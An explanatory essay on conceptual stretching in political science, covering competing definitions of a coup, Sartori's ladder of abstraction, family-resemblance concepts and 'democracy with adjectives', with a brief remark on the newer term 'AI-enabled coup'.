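# Concept stretching and the naming of new kinds of power seizure, from "coups with adjectives" to "AI-enabled coups"

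## What counts as a coup, and what is a concept made of?

Conceptual stretching means applying an established term to cases that lack its defining attributes, without admitting that its meaning has changed. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori set out the problem in 1970. Scholars who compare countries have argued over it since, because they need words such as "democracy" to mean the same thing in every country they study. "Coup" is another such word. Academics now roughly define a coup (short for the French *coup d'état*, or "blow of state") as an illegal attempt by people inside the state to remove its leader. Yet politicians, journalists and scholars also speak of "soft", "parliamentary" and "judicial" coups, and some writers on artificial intelligence now warn of "AI-enabled coups". Whether any of these phrases describes a kind of coup depends on how "coup" is defined, which first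 requires knowing what goes into a definition.

### Intension and extension

The intension of a concept is the set of attributes that define it, and its extension is the set of cases it covers. For example, if a bicycle is defined as a vehicle with two wheels, one behind the other, which the rider drives by pedalling, those attributes are the intension and all bicycles are the extension. Dropping the attribute "two wheels" would bring in tricycles, while adding "folds in half" would exclude most bicycles. As a rule, the more attributes a concept has, the fewer cases it covers.

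When it is unclear whether a word applies, people go back to its intension. An electric bicycle whose motor helps only while the rider pedals seems to count as a bicycle. One with a throttle, which can go for miles without pedaling, counts only if it is enough that the rider *could* pedal. People can't settle this by examining the machine more closely, because they have to decide which attributes the word requires.

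The intension of "coup" is a short list of criteria, and its extension is a long list of dated events. Political scientists who want to explain coups statistically have to write out the extension in full. Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019), in *Coup with Adjectives*, observe that scholars have traditionally treated each criterion as necessary and all of them together as sufficient, so an event that misses one does not count as a coup, however much it resembles one.

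### Three criteria for a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier studies and found little disagreement about who the target of a coup is, but much more about who can carry one out and by what means. Their own definition has three parts: the perpetrators are the military or other elites within the state apparatus, the target is the sitting executive, and the attempt is illegal and overt.

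Powell and Thyne took a middle course on who can carry out a coup. Seven of the fourteen studies allowed only the armed or security forces, while others allowed almost any organised faction. Powell and Thyne argue that a military-only rule would skew the data towards successes, because civilians in government often make the first move and the army decides afterwards whether to join. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup that failed because too little of the military backed him, and a military-only rule would have excluded it. Under their definition, foreigners may help with a coup but not lead it. The overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA. The fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 does not count because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

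Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup only if it targets the chief executive personally. They therefore exclude the events of December 1964 in South Vietnam, when officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders but did not try to remove the president.

Illegality separates a coup from political pressure. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong advised the prime minister to step down. Because this was legal, Powell and Thyne do not call it a coup. "Overt" means that someone made a visible attempt to take power. This excludes plots and rumours, partly because newspapers often miss them and governments have reason to invent them as a pretext for repression. A coup need not be violent, and most coup attempts are bloodless.

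Powell and Thyne also use a threshold of seven days, but only to tell success from failure. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for only three days, so theirs counts as a failed coup attempt. Powell and Thyne concede that the week is somewhat arbitrary.

Legality is the hardest of these criteria to apply. In 2009 the Honduran military removed President Manuel Zelaya, and the country's Supreme Court declared the removal legal. Powell and Thyne list it as a coup. Marsteintredet and Malamud agree, but add that the literature had not discussed who should decide whether a removal is legal. A national court may be partisan, an international organisation has political interests, and the press and foreign scholars often work from incomplete information. Powell and Thyne's own wording also varies. The codebook they issued with their data in 2011 has "head of state"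 and "unconstitutional" where their article has "executive" and "illegal". In Thailand the head of state is a king and the executive is a prime minister, so the two versions define different targets. Powell and Thyne's data page, where they recorded an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, still uses the article's wording.

How much work the criteria do is plain from what they removed. Merging the fourteen earlier lists gave Powell and Thyne 1,259 alleged coups. They kept 450, added seven that the lists had missed, and arrived at 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. For 171 of the rejected events they could find no evidence at all. Most of the others had happened, or at least someone had alleged them, but they were something else:

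- 167 involved no overt move to take power, mostly plots and rumours
- 153 were insurgent fighting
- 52 were seizures of power by the sitting leader
- 46 did not threaten the chief executive's position
- 45 were legal
- 43 were popular protests

The rest included assassinations by outsiders and foreign invasions. Powell and Thyne note that these are errors only by their own definition, and that most fit the original authors' definitions.

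### One event, four definitions

The storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 set off a public dispute over the word "coup". Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) then compared thirteen definitions in *Forum*, the oldest from 1639. Three of the recent ones differ from Powell and Thyne's, each in a different way.

Singh (2014) requires a coalition that includes some part of the armed forces, police or paramilitaries and intends to overthrow the government, so a plot by ministers alone would not count. The restriction suits Singh's aim of explaining military coups. Nardulli and colleagues (2013) start from the sudden and irregular removal of the executive, but also count organised efforts to displace the highest authorities of any other branch of government. By that definition, the South Vietnamese officers of 1964 probably did carry out a coup. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019) define a coup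 as an attempt by people with present or past links to the state apparatus to take over the executive branch in less than seven days. Their week limits how long the seizure may take, whereas Powell and Thyne's measures how long the new rulers last.

In an invented republic, the vice-president, cabinet secretary and head of the civil service announce that the president is unfit to rule. The constitution leaves that judgement to a two-thirds vote of parliament, but they do not ask for one. They lock the president's staff out of the government's computer networks, cancel the president's power to sign payments, and bring the ministries under their control one at a time. No soldier or police officer takes part. On the twelfth day the last ministry gives in and the president leaves the country.

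The table shows whether this event and two variations count as coups. In the first variation, the same officials bring a company of police and finish in two days. In the second, the president is the aggressor and sends an army battalion to shut parliament and the supreme court in one afternoon.

| Definition | Officials, twelve days, no armed force | Officials with police, two days | President shuts parliament and court |
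|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Coup | Coup | Not a coup: the executive is not the target |
| Singh | Not a coup: no soldiers or police | Coup | Not a coup: the government stays in office |
| Nardulli and colleagues | Coup, if twelve days is "sudden" | Coup | Coup: two other branches lose their authority |
| Bjørnskov and Rode | Not a coup: it took too long | Coup | Not a coup: the president already runs the executive |

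The four definitions agree only on the version with police and a two-day timetable, which is also the one that most resembles the coups of the 1960s. They differ on the other two, and further investigation couldn't settle the matter because the republic is invented and there are no more facts to find. Some of the cells are also debatable. If the officials had planned to finish in five days but took twelve, Bjørnskov and Rode's wording leaves unclear whether that counts as an "attempt" to take power in less than seven.

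Real datasets differ in the same way. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a University of Illinois database that continues the work of Nardulli's team, contains 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 281 are conspiracies, a category that Powell and Thyne exclude on principle. The two projects cover different years, so their totals can't be compared directly. A better measure of the gap is the Cline Center's January 2025 revision, which added 94 events, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Better sources may account for a few of the 66, since Powell and Thyne discarded some events for lack of evidence. But researchers studying whether coups are becoming rarer, or what causes them, will work with different events depending on which dataset they use.

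### How the word changed sides

None of the modern definitions would have made sense to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, the first writer to treat the subject seriously. In 1639 he described coups as "bold and extraordinary acts that princes are forced to undertake" in desperate situations, against the ordinary law but for the general good. A coup in this sense was carried out by the ruler and preserved his authority. The best-known example, according to Powell and colleagues, is Louis XIII's campaign against the Huguenots, the French Protestants, at La Rochelle in 1628.

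The French Revolution changed this usage. Within about sixty years, French writers applied the word to General Napoleon Bonaparte's seizure of power in 1799 from the Directory, then the government; to General Malet's failed attempt to oust Napoleon in 1812; and to the dissolution of the National Assembly in 1851 by Napoleon's nephew, who was already head of state. The ruler could now be the attacker or the victim. Marsteintredet and Malamud connect the change to the end of absolute monarchy. Once people held that sovereignty belonged to the nation, the ruler and the state were separate, and part of the state could turn against the ruler.

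Lexicographers were slow to record the reversal. An earlier historian of the term dated it in *Webster's* dictionary to the 1961 edition, which describes a sudden use of force "unseating the personnel of government", but Powell and colleagues found much the same idea in the 1907 edition. Scholars narrowed the word further during the Cold War, when soldiers were overthrowing governments across Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, and most made the armed forces part of the definition. Since then, nearly all scholars who collect global data have counted coups by civilians again, though only by civilians who belong to the state.

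Naudé's sense of the term, in which a ruler breaks the law to strengthen his own power, has not come back. It was the most common use in the seventeenth century, but Powell and Thyne removed 52 such cases from their list.

### Neighbouring terms

That older sense is now called a self-coup (in Spanish *autogolpe*), the illegal seizure of further power by a sitting executive against other state institutions, as when President Alberto Fujimori moved against Peru's congress and constitution in 1992. An impeachment is the removal of a chief executive by a state institution, normally the legislature, under a legal procedure. A revolution is defined here as the illegal removal of a government by people outside the state apparatus, though most historians would also want mass participation and a change in the social order. Marsteintredet and Malamud show that each of these differs from a coup on a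 single criterion. The self-coup has a different target, the impeachment uses legal tactics, and the revolution has different perpetrators. Democratic backsliding, which is less like a coup than these three, is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, usually by an elected government and often through laws that a parliament has properly passed.

The choice between these terms can affect foreign aid. United States law requires the government to suspend aid to a country after a coup, and the European Union has similar clauses, but an impeachment should not trigger a suspension. This gives an ousted president a reason to call the removal a coup and those responsible a reason to avoid the word.

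Scholars drew all of these distinctions after the fact, with real cases to argue about. Writers on artificial intelligence are now naming seizures of power that nobody has yet observed. In April 2025, for example, the research organisation Forethought used "AI-enabled coup" for the seizure of a state by one person or a small group with the help of advanced AI. Powell and Thyne could test their criteria on 1,259 alleged coups, and critics can still object that they excluded the wrong ones. A label for something that has not happened has an intension but, so far, an empty extension, so critics can examine only the attributes in its definition and the choice of the word "coup".

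## What is conceptual stretching, and how can it be avoided?

In the 1960s, scholars of comparative politics had many new cases and few words made for them, the opposite of the problem facing people now naming AI-enabled coups. The world had about 80 states in 1946, and Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, expected 150 before long. Many of the new states had institutions unlike those of the West, where scholars had developed the vocabulary of politics over centuries. Sartori thought researchers could not avoid the difficulty by studying only familiar countries, because they compare countries to test general claims, and a claim of the form "if this, then that" must be tested against every case it covers, which in principle means the whole world.

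Scholars could hardly invent a new vocabulary, so they took what Sartori called the line of least resistance and broadened the old words. Someone who had learned the word "participation" in one setting used it more loosely in another where it didn't quite fit, without having to announce a new definition. Some scholars broadened terms deliberately, hoping that vaguer ones would be freer of Western values.

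### Travelling, stretching and the ladder

A concept travels, rather than stretches, when scholars apply it to new cases that have its defining attributes. Sartori took an example of stretching from the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who noticed that "village" can mislead readers about India, where settlements may lack the minimum cohesion that the word implies elsewhere.

Widening a concept makes it less informative about each case, so legitimate widening and stretching can look much the same. Sartori distinguished them by how the information is lost. A scholar can legitimately widen a concept by removing an attribute and keeping the others as precise as before. A scholar stretches it by keeping every attribute in the definition but blurring what the attributes mean, so that nobody can tell which cases the concept covers or why. Sartori called the result a counterfeit of a general concept.

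Sartori used a ladder to describe how a concept can be broadened without being stretched. Concepts on the lowest rungs have many attributes and few cases, and each step up removes attributes and brings in cases. His example, adapted from the sociologist Neil Smelser, concerns the people who carry out a ruler's decisions. At the bottom are French and English state employees, whom a researcher can describe in detail. Above them is "civil service", which presupposes a modern state. "Administration" drops that requirement but keeps some associations with bureaucracy, so it applies more widely but not universally. "Staff" applies even to societies with no formal government. A historian can therefore accurately compare the staff of a medieval kingdom with that of a modern republic, provided that no later step in the argument depends on the staff having salaries, exams or any other mark of a civil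 service.

Sartori called this the ladder of abstraction. Collier and Mahon (1993) renamed it the ladder of generality in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, because people usually contrast "abstract" with "concrete", while the ladder orders concepts by how general they are.

Mair, in *Concepts and concept formation*, compares a concept to a hot-air balloon, which has to shed weight before it can rise and give a view of more countryside. He illustrates this with political parties. Sartori's minimal definition, near the top, covers parties almost anywhere because it requires only a political group with an official label that can place candidates in public office through elections, free or unfree. The mass party is lower down. It also has a large and fairly uniform membership, an organisation that keeps working between elections, and leaders who answer to the members, and it may have been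 common only in Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s. The "business firm" party is lower still, and researchers have identified it once in Spain and once in Italy.

Knowing a concept's level of abstraction can clear up a dispute. In 2001 the political scientist Philippe Schmitter argued that parties risked becoming irrelevant in the new democracies of east central Europe. Mair and a colleague replied that Schmitter had the mass party in mind, and that other kinds of party could still matter. Even so, Mair found Schmitter's claim more interesting. A claim about when mass parties emerge could turn out to be wrong, whereas the claim that every democracy has parties in the minimal sense is true but uninformative.

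Sartori also limited how far a concept could climb the ladder of abstraction, since he wanted every concept to keep at least one fairly precise attribute. He conceded that this might be too strict for the most abstract concepts, and for those he asked only that scholars be able to say what the concept does *not* cover. He thought one school of American political scientists failed even that test. They explained politics in terms of groups but never said what would not count as a group, so their theory applied everywhere, whatever the facts were. They inspired a good deal of field research in the 1950s, but the researchers used ordinary, narrower ideas of a group, and the theory had little bearing on what they found.

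### Participation and mobilisation

One of Sartori's fullest examples concerns "participation" and "mobilisation", which had opposite meanings in their original Western context. In Western democracies, "participation" meant that free citizens took part in politics by choice and according to their own judgement. "Mobilisation" was a military term, associated especially with Germany's total mobilisation in the First World War, and it entered politics through parties organised like militias, above all the Fascists and the Nazis. It meant that the authorities set a passive population in motion, by persuasion or coercion. Sartori pointed out that individuals participate, but are mobilised by somebody else.

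When scholars began comparing politics worldwide, they took words out of the settings they came from. "Mobilisation" came to mean any process that activates a society, and "participation" covered both voluntary activity and activity that a regime had organised from above. Sartori objected that this usage assumed similarities that needed evidence. If a scholar describes the subjects of a totalitarian state as participating, the word suggests that democratic participation happens there too, at least to some extent. If a scholar writes that democracies mobilise their citizens, readers may infer that democracies do so more or less as totalitarian regimes do. Sartori allowed that either could be true, but giving two things the same name doesn't show that they are alike. He called a likeness that exists only in the naming a pseudo-equivalence.

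Suppose a researcher wants to know whether participation makes governments last longer, and measures it by attendance at rallies. In one country people come because they support the speaker, and in another because their employer checks attendance. If the second government outlasts the first, the researcher may credit participation for stability that owes more to coercion. The researcher can avoid this by moving up the ladder to "attendance at political events", which has fewer attributes than "participation" because it leaves out why people came. After comparing attendance in both countries, the researcher can go down a rung and separate those who chose to come from those who were compelled.

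Sartori thought that stretching a word could also lead to bad predictions. In the West, "pluralism" meant a society in which people accept dissent and believe that independent groups should develop at every level. Scholars who called African societies pluralistic because they were divided into tribes might expect Africans to solve their problems as Western societies do. Sartori expected otherwise, because fragmentation in medieval Europe had led to absolute monarchy. This comparison is sweeping, but his objection to stretching the word doesn't depend on it.

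### The cat-dog

Two decades later, in *Comparing and Miscomparing* (1991), Sartori told a story about a doctoral student who needs an original topic and settles on the cat-dog. With a $100,000 grant, he spends three years testing whether all cat-dogs bark. Many do, but many don't. He then spends another $100,000 and three more years testing whether they all miaow, with the same result. Finally the oracle of Delphi tells him that the cat-dog does not exist.

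Cats and dogs exist and can be put in one set, but the student could never have found a law about that set, because nobody had sorted its members by anything related to the noise they make. Sartori blamed the cat-dogs in political science on four errors: parochialism, misclassification, degreeism and conceptual stretching.

Parochialism means studying one country while ignoring the terms used elsewhere. In 1988 an American scholar wrote about "coalition government in the United States". Elsewhere, a coalition government is a cabinet of several parties that a parliament votes into office and keeps there. The American arrangement has none of these features, so adding it to a dataset of coalition governments would spoil the data.

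Misclassification puts unlike things in one class. Scholars had long used "one-party" for Japan, where one party kept winning competitive elections; for Mexico, where the ruling party licensed a limited opposition; and for the Soviet Union, which allowed no other party. Sartori insisted that a classification should rest on a single criterion, which here would admit only countries that have no second party and don't allow one. He saw no way to test Samuel Huntington's hypothesis that one-party systems tend to arise from deep social divisions while all three countries were in the class. An explanation that worked for the Soviet Union would probably fail in Japan, and a researcher couldn't tell whether the hypothesis or the category was wrong.

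Degreeism is Sartori's name for the habit of treating every difference in kind as a difference of degree. If all countries are more or less democratic, a researcher has to choose where on the scale democracy begins, and the countries that contradict a hypothesis usually lie close to that line. The researcher can then remove the exceptions by moving the line a little.

Scholars have often contested this part of the argument. According to Mair, one critic objected that if we may measure differences only within a class, we can never compare the political culture of democracies with that of dictatorships. Mair answers that we can compare them by moving up the ladder to "regime", which includes both. Another critic argued that some concepts, such as national wealth, are inherently quantities. Mair replies that economists must still define national wealth before they can measure it. Both replies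 seem right, but they don't show that scales are dishonest. Powell and Thyne apply their seven-day threshold to every coup attempt, which guards against the abuse that worried Sartori.

Sartori illustrated stretching with the word "constitution". The claim that constitutions obstruct tyranny has some merit if a constitution is something that limits the government, but it is plainly false if the word means any form of state, because tyrannies then have constitutions too. He thought "ideology" had been stretched even further, so that it now applied to everything.

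Stretching can also occur within one study, between its case studies and its statistical test. Ahram (2011), in *Concepts and Measurement in Multimethod Research*, examined Evan Lieberman's 2003 book on why some states adopt more redistributive taxes than others. Lieberman traced the difference to how a country's founding documents define the nation. South Africa's constitution of 1909 enshrined white supremacy and did not recognise regional differences, and rich whites then accepted taxes that helped poor whites. Brazil's constitution of 1891 was federal and racially inclusive, and its white elite resisted redistribution. Lieberman then found a matching pattern in a statistical test on 69 countries. Ahram objected that only six of the 69 had both the racial divisions and one of the two constitutional arrangements from the case studies, while 43 were neither racially fragmented nor federal.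 Lieberman's explanation, that official racial or regional categories steer existing divisions, hardly applies to those 43, so something else must account for much of the correlation.

### Concepts without a common core

The concepts discussed so far are classical, meaning that a case must have every attribute to qualify. Collier and Mahon objected that many concepts don't work this way, and that applying the ladder to them too strictly may lead researchers to abandon a useful category. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such concepts to a family whose members look alike, though no single feature is common to all of them.

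Collier and Mahon imagine six cases and six attributes. Each case has five of the attributes, and each lacks a different one. A researcher who starts with one case will define the concept by its five attributes. The second case lacks one of these, so the researcher avoids stretching the concept by moving up a rung, to a definition with only the four shared attributes. A third case leaves three. After all six, no attribute remains and the researcher gives up the concept, even though any two of the cases share four attributes. A researcher who looked at all six together would see the resemblance, but one trained on classical concepts might still reject the category as weak.

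They see a similar pattern in "corporatism", a system in which the state structures, subsidises and controls organisations such as trade unions. Scholars reasonably used the word for labour relations in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, although the four countries did each of these things differently.

Collier and Mahon also describe radial categories, an idea they took from the linguist George Lakoff. A radial category has a central case and variants that each have only some of its attributes. In the conventional American picture, a mother is a woman who supplies half of a child's genes, gives birth to the child, brings it up and is married to the father. Birth mothers, genetic mothers and stepmothers are variants. There are more birth mothers than mothers in the full conventional sense because a birth mother has fewer conditions to meet.

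Researchers can avoid conceptual stretching by claiming less about a country, which sometimes means dropping an adjective and sometimes means adding one. "Bureaucratic authoritarianism" is a regime in which soldiers, technocrats and international capital combine against the popular classes. If a country doesn't quite fit, a researcher can drop the adjective and call it authoritarian. With "democracy", on Collier and Mahon's account, a researcher can claim less by adding an adjective, for example by calling a country an "electoral democracy" when it holds competitive elections but lacks other democratic institutions.

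Radial categories are largely compatible with Sartori's framework, because categories with fewer attributes still cover more cases, as on his ladder. In Collier and Mahon's illustration, full democracy combines effective participation by citizens, limits on state power, and relative economic equality. Participatory democracy has only participation, liberal democracy has participation and limits, and popular democracy has participation and equality. But the categories with fewer attributes keep the name "democracy", so scholars still dispute whether the cases in them are truly democratic. Collier and Mahon recall no such dispute over whether bureaucratic authoritarian regimes were truly authoritarian. Mair finds radial categories complex and hard to adapt to real cases.

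### Counting the combinations

Family resemblance is a more serious difficulty, because it breaks the link between the number of attributes and the number of cases. If a country either has or lacks each of the same three attributes of democracy, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. One combination has all three, three have two, three have one, and one has none. In the table, P stands for participation, L for limits on state power and E for equality.

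| Rule for membership | Combinations that qualify | Number out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| All three attributes | PLE | 1 |
| Participation and limits (equality dropped) | PLE, PL | 2 |
| Participation (limits and equality dropped) | PLE, PL, PE, P | 4 |
| At least two of the three | PLE, PL, PE, LE | 4 |
| At least one of the three | PLE, PL, PE, LE, P, L, E | 7 |

Moving up the ladder means dropping equality and then limits, which expands the category from one combination of attributes to two and then four. Requiring at least two of the three attributes, and then at least one, expands it to four and then seven, although all three stay on the list. These are counts of combinations, and the number of countries in each is a separate matter. If every country with two of the attributes also had the third, relaxing the rule from three to two would add no countries.

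Under such a rule, adding an attribute to the definition can enlarge the category. If a definition with three attributes gains a fourth, a rule that requires all of them admits one in 16 possible combinations, down from one in eight. A rule that requires at least two admits 11 in 16, up from four in eight, because every country that already qualified still does and some others join. Mair reports the general point from Gary Goertz's 2006 book on concepts that joining attributes with "and" shrinks a category, while joining them with "or" enlarges it.

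Both of Sartori's articles predate this objection, but they suggest a reply. In 1970 Sartori adopted a standard definition of a word's intension as the characteristics that a thing *must* have for the word to apply. Under the rule "at least two of the three", a country can lack any one of participation, limits and equality and still qualify. By Sartori's definition, the category's intension therefore includes none of the three attributes, even if they stay on the list, so the category can be expected to cover more cases.

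Sartori would probably call the result a cat-dog. A category defined by participation and one defined by "at least two of the three" attributes each admit four combinations. But every country in the participation category has participation, so a researcher can test a theory about its effects on all of them. In the "at least two" category, one of the four combinations lacks participation, and the theory may fail there even if it is right about participation. Under "at least one", three of the seven combinations lack it, and a country with only participation shares no listed attribute with a country that has only equality. Such rules also conflict with his 1991 requirement that a class rest on a single criterion.

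This argument is convincing against "at least one", but less so against "at least two". A country that meets two of the three conditions lacks only one attribute, whereas the participation category admits a country with neither limits on the state nor equality, which few people would call a democracy. Any two combinations in the "at least two" category also share at least one attribute. The rule passes the test that Sartori set for the top of the ladder, because it clearly excludes the four combinations with one attribute or none. Openly loosening a rule is not stretching. A scholar stretches a concept by publishing a definition with three required attributes, admitting cases with two, and reasoning as if they all had three.

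Mair has a different worry, that a family resemblance concept has no obvious limit. If new cases can add attributes to the list, and the longer list then admits more cases, the category can grow until it excludes nothing. He compares this to the film *Wedding Crashers*, in which strangers turn up at weddings claiming some connection to the family. A fixed list and threshold would prevent this, but someone would still have to explain why two attributes are enough.

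Collier and Mahon ask researchers to explain how the attributes on the list are related before relying on the resemblance. One of their examples is a 1969 study of political participation in the United States and four other countries by Norman Nie, G. Bingham Powell and Kenneth Prewitt. In the other four countries, party membership meant roughly the same thing and could serve as one sign of participation. In the United States it had a different form and meaning, so the researchers counted involvement in election campaigns instead. They gave a reason for this substitution that other scholars could examine and reject.

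## What does adding an adjective to a concept do?

When a case doesn't quite fit a concept, scholars usually put an adjective in front of the old word rather than work out a new rule for what the concept covers. The adjective can add to the word's meaning or subtract from it. A folding bicycle has everything a bicycle has, and it also folds. A balance bicycle, which a toddler pushes along with both feet, has no pedals, so it isn't a bicycle under any definition that requires pedalling. The two phrases have the same grammar, so readers need to know already what a bicycle is to tell that "folding" adds an attribute and "balance" removes one.

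Political scientists faced this problem with "democracy" in the last decades of the twentieth century, when many countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the former communist world moved away from authoritarian rule. The new regimes shared important features with the older democracies but differed greatly from them and from one another, so scholars added adjectives to the word. Collier and Levitsky (1996), in *Democracy ‘with Adjectives’*, found more than 550 such phrases, many times the number of countries under study. They included "neopatrimonial democracy", "military-dominated democracy" and even "authoritarian democracy".

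Collier and Levitsky (1997), in *Democracy with Adjectives*, traced the many adjectives attached to "democracy" to two goals that can conflict. Scholars wanted to tell the new regimes apart in some detail and to avoid stretching "democracy" to countries that weren't democratic.

Most of these scholars defined democracy by its procedures and kept the list of attributes as short as they thought workable. The usual list, which Collier and Levitsky call the procedural minimum, requires fully contested elections without massive fraud, full suffrage, and effective civil liberties such as freedom of speech, assembly and association. Some scholars required only elections, a definition that counted El Salvador, Mexico and Singapore as democracies in the 1980s despite common violations of civil liberties.

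### Why the ladder can't serve both goals

Scholars can move down Sartori's ladder to a more detailed concept by adding an attribute. "Parliamentary democracy", "two-party democracy" and "federal democracy" are classical subtypes, which refer to full democracies with an additional feature. Scholars needed such terms to debate, for instance, whether parliamentary democracies last longer than presidential ones. But a classical subtype avoids conceptual stretching only if the country is a democracy. Guatemala probably didn't meet the procedural minimum for democracy in the mid-1990s, so calling it a "presidential democracy" would have stretched the concept, even though it did have a presidential executive.

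A scholar who doubts that Guatemala is a democracy can instead move up the ladder. Democracy is a kind of regime, so "regime" is certainly safe, but it is nearly uninformative. Most scholars who moved up stopped halfway, at terms such as "civilian regime", "competitive regime" and "electoral regime". These terms have adjectives too, but they are subtypes of "regime", so using one doesn't commit a scholar to the claim that the country is a democracy. However, "electoral regime" covers Britain as well as Guatemala, and the scholar wanted to describe the difference between them. Each move therefore serves one goal at the expense of the other.

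### Adjectives that take an attribute away

Collier and Levitsky found that scholars had often escaped this trade-off with what they call a diminished subtype, in which the adjective identifies an attribute that the case lacks. An "illiberal democracy" has contested elections and full suffrage but inadequate civil liberties. A "male democracy" lacks full suffrage, and a "controlled democracy" lacks full contestation, perhaps because the government has banned an important party. Collier and Levitsky (1996) judged diminished subtypes to be by far the most common strategy in the literature.

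Let A stand for contested elections without massive fraud, B for full suffrage, C for civil liberties, and D for a government that answers to parliament. A democracy has A, B and C. If "electoral regime" means a regime with A and B, Collier and Levitsky's example of three countries can be written as follows.

| Category | Attributes | Britain | United States | Guatemala, mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
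| Electoral regime | A and B, with or without C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Democracy | A and B and C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parliamentary democracy | A and B and C and D | Yes | No | No |
| Illiberal democracy | A and B and not C | No | No | Yes |

Moving up the ladder changes the definition of democracy from "A and B and C", where C is civil liberties, to "A and B, with or without C". A diminished subtype changes it to "A and B and not C". Calling a country an electoral regime therefore leaves open whether it has civil liberties, while calling it an illiberal democracy specifies that it lacks them. Of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C, "electoral regime" fits two and "illiberal democracy" fits one, as does "democracy", so the diminished subtype is exactly as specific as the original concept.

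The electoral regimes are the democracies and the illiberal democracies put together. Suppose 60 countries have A and B, and 45 of them also have C (civil liberties). There are then 60 electoral regimes, 45 democracies and 15 illiberal democracies. If only 20 of the 60 had civil liberties, there would be 20 democracies and 40 illiberal democracies. Removing a requirement can never shrink a category, but replacing "C" with "not C" can make it larger or smaller, depending on the countries.

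This precision depends on the scholar stating which attribute is missing. If "partial democracy" means only that one of the three is absent, it fits three combinations and is vaguer than "electoral regime". Even careful scholars can use the same adjective differently. Collier and Levitsky list "limited democracy" as one scholar's term for a country without full suffrage, but Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter used the same English phrase for a country without full civil liberties. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether B or C is missing.

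### Kinds and parts

Collier and Levitsky (2009) explained why a diminished subtype has no place on Sartori's ladder. They separated two structures that earlier writers had often treated as one, in *Conceptual Hierarchies in Comparative Research*.

In a kind hierarchy, a plainer name for Sartori's ladder, each concept is a kind of the concept above it. In an example from the sociologist Max Weber, patrimonial authority is a kind of traditional authority, traditional authority is a kind of authority, and authority is the legitimate kind of domination.

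In a part–whole hierarchy, the lower items are components of the higher one. A branch, for example, is part of a tree, not a kind of tree. Schmitter divided a national political regime into five parts, including an electoral and a constitutional part. A scholar forms a diminished subtype by noting that one part of a whole is missing or incomplete while most of the others are in place.

The distinction matters most when scholars apply a finding about one category to another. If all democracies have some property, parliamentary democracies have it too, but illiberal democracies may not. Suppose researchers find that democracies seldom start wars with each other because a free press exposes weak cases for war. That finding would give no reason to expect the same of a country with fair elections and a censored press, though the name "illiberal democracy" may lead people to expect it.

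Readers can't tell from an adjective alone whether a scholar means a full or a diminished instance of a concept, so they have to check the scholar's definition. O'Donnell's "delegative democracy" is a regime in which the other branches of government barely check the president. His minimum definition of democracy didn't include checks between branches, so he considered a delegative democracy a full democracy, though a troubling one. Collier had once classified it as a diminished subtype, as the phrase suggests, but he and Levitsky corrected the classification. Under a definition that does include those checks, the same regime lacks a defining attribute of democracy.

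A diminished subtype doesn't need an extra adjective. The sociologist Theda Skocpol defined a social revolution as one that transforms both social and political structures, and a political revolution as one that transforms only political structures. Collier and Levitsky point out that a political revolution, in her usage, is a social revolution with one part missing.

Strictly speaking, something short of a democracy can't be a subtype of democracy, because a subtype in the ordinary sense has everything that its parent has. Collier and Levitsky grant that the word is loose. They considered "blend", a term from cognitive linguistics for a concept that derives only partly from another, but kept "subtype" because it was simpler. The loose usage does no harm if the scholar says openly that the case falls short. It becomes a serious problem when a scholar counts the diminished cases in the total,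 for instance by reporting that the number of democracies has risen when the increase consists of illiberal ones.

### Changing the definition

Scholars have also changed the definition of democracy itself, which the strategies so far leave alone. After the return to elections in Chile, Paraguay and several Central American countries, the armed forces kept "reserved domains" in which the elected government had little or no authority. People called these countries democracies because they had held free elections. Some scholars disagreed and added a further attribute to the definition, that the elected government must, to a reasonable degree, have effective power to govern.

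Collier and Levitsky use the term "precising" for adding a defining attribute to a concept so that it excludes doubtful new cases. One such attribute of democracy is that the elected government controls the army. Scholars of the older industrial democracies had often taken this for granted because it was true there, and the Latin American cases prompted others to write it down. With the longer definition, some scholars no longer counted Chile, El Salvador and Paraguay as democracies. The change was widely accepted, but scholars still disagreed about some countries. Rhoda Rabkin, who studied Chile after 1990, argued that the army's independence didn't challenge the elected government enough to make the country even a borderline case.

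Precising serves both original goals. It also affects the most other terms, because every subtype takes its meaning from the root concept. For example, "tutelary democracy" is a term for countries whose elected governments have to defer to a powerful military. Under the three-attribute definition, such a country can be fully democratic, and "tutelary" adds a fact about it. Under the four-attribute definition, the country lacks a defining attribute, so the phrase names a diminished subtype. Two scholars could apply the term to the same country and not notice that they disagree about whether it is a democracy.

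Collier and Levitsky therefore warn against "definitional gerrymandering", by which they mean writing a new definition for each awkward case. Two other proposals show where scholars have resisted:

- Francisco Weffort and O'Donnell thought that near-feudal social relations in parts of Brazil made citizenship there hollow. Weffort added "some level of social equality" to the definition, and O'Donnell added something similar. Few others followed, partly because scholars had deliberately left social conditions out of the definition so that they could study them as causes or consequences of democracy.
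- Other scholars wanted to require checks on the executive, with presidents such as Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor de Mello in Brazil in mind, who made extensive use of decrees and went around their legislatures. This didn't catch on either.

Collier and Levitsky defend treating generals and overbearing presidents differently. Where the army can overrule the government, the people voters elected do not govern, whereas an overbearing president was at least elected. Collier and Levitsky would count such a president's regime as minimally democratic while it keeps holding presidential elections, generally respects civil liberties and the legislature, and doesn't ban or dissolve opposition parties. They add that Peru failed this test in 1992. The argument will persuade people who see elections as the core of democracy, but those who think limits on power matter just as much have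 no reason to accept it, since the generals and the president have each removed something essential.

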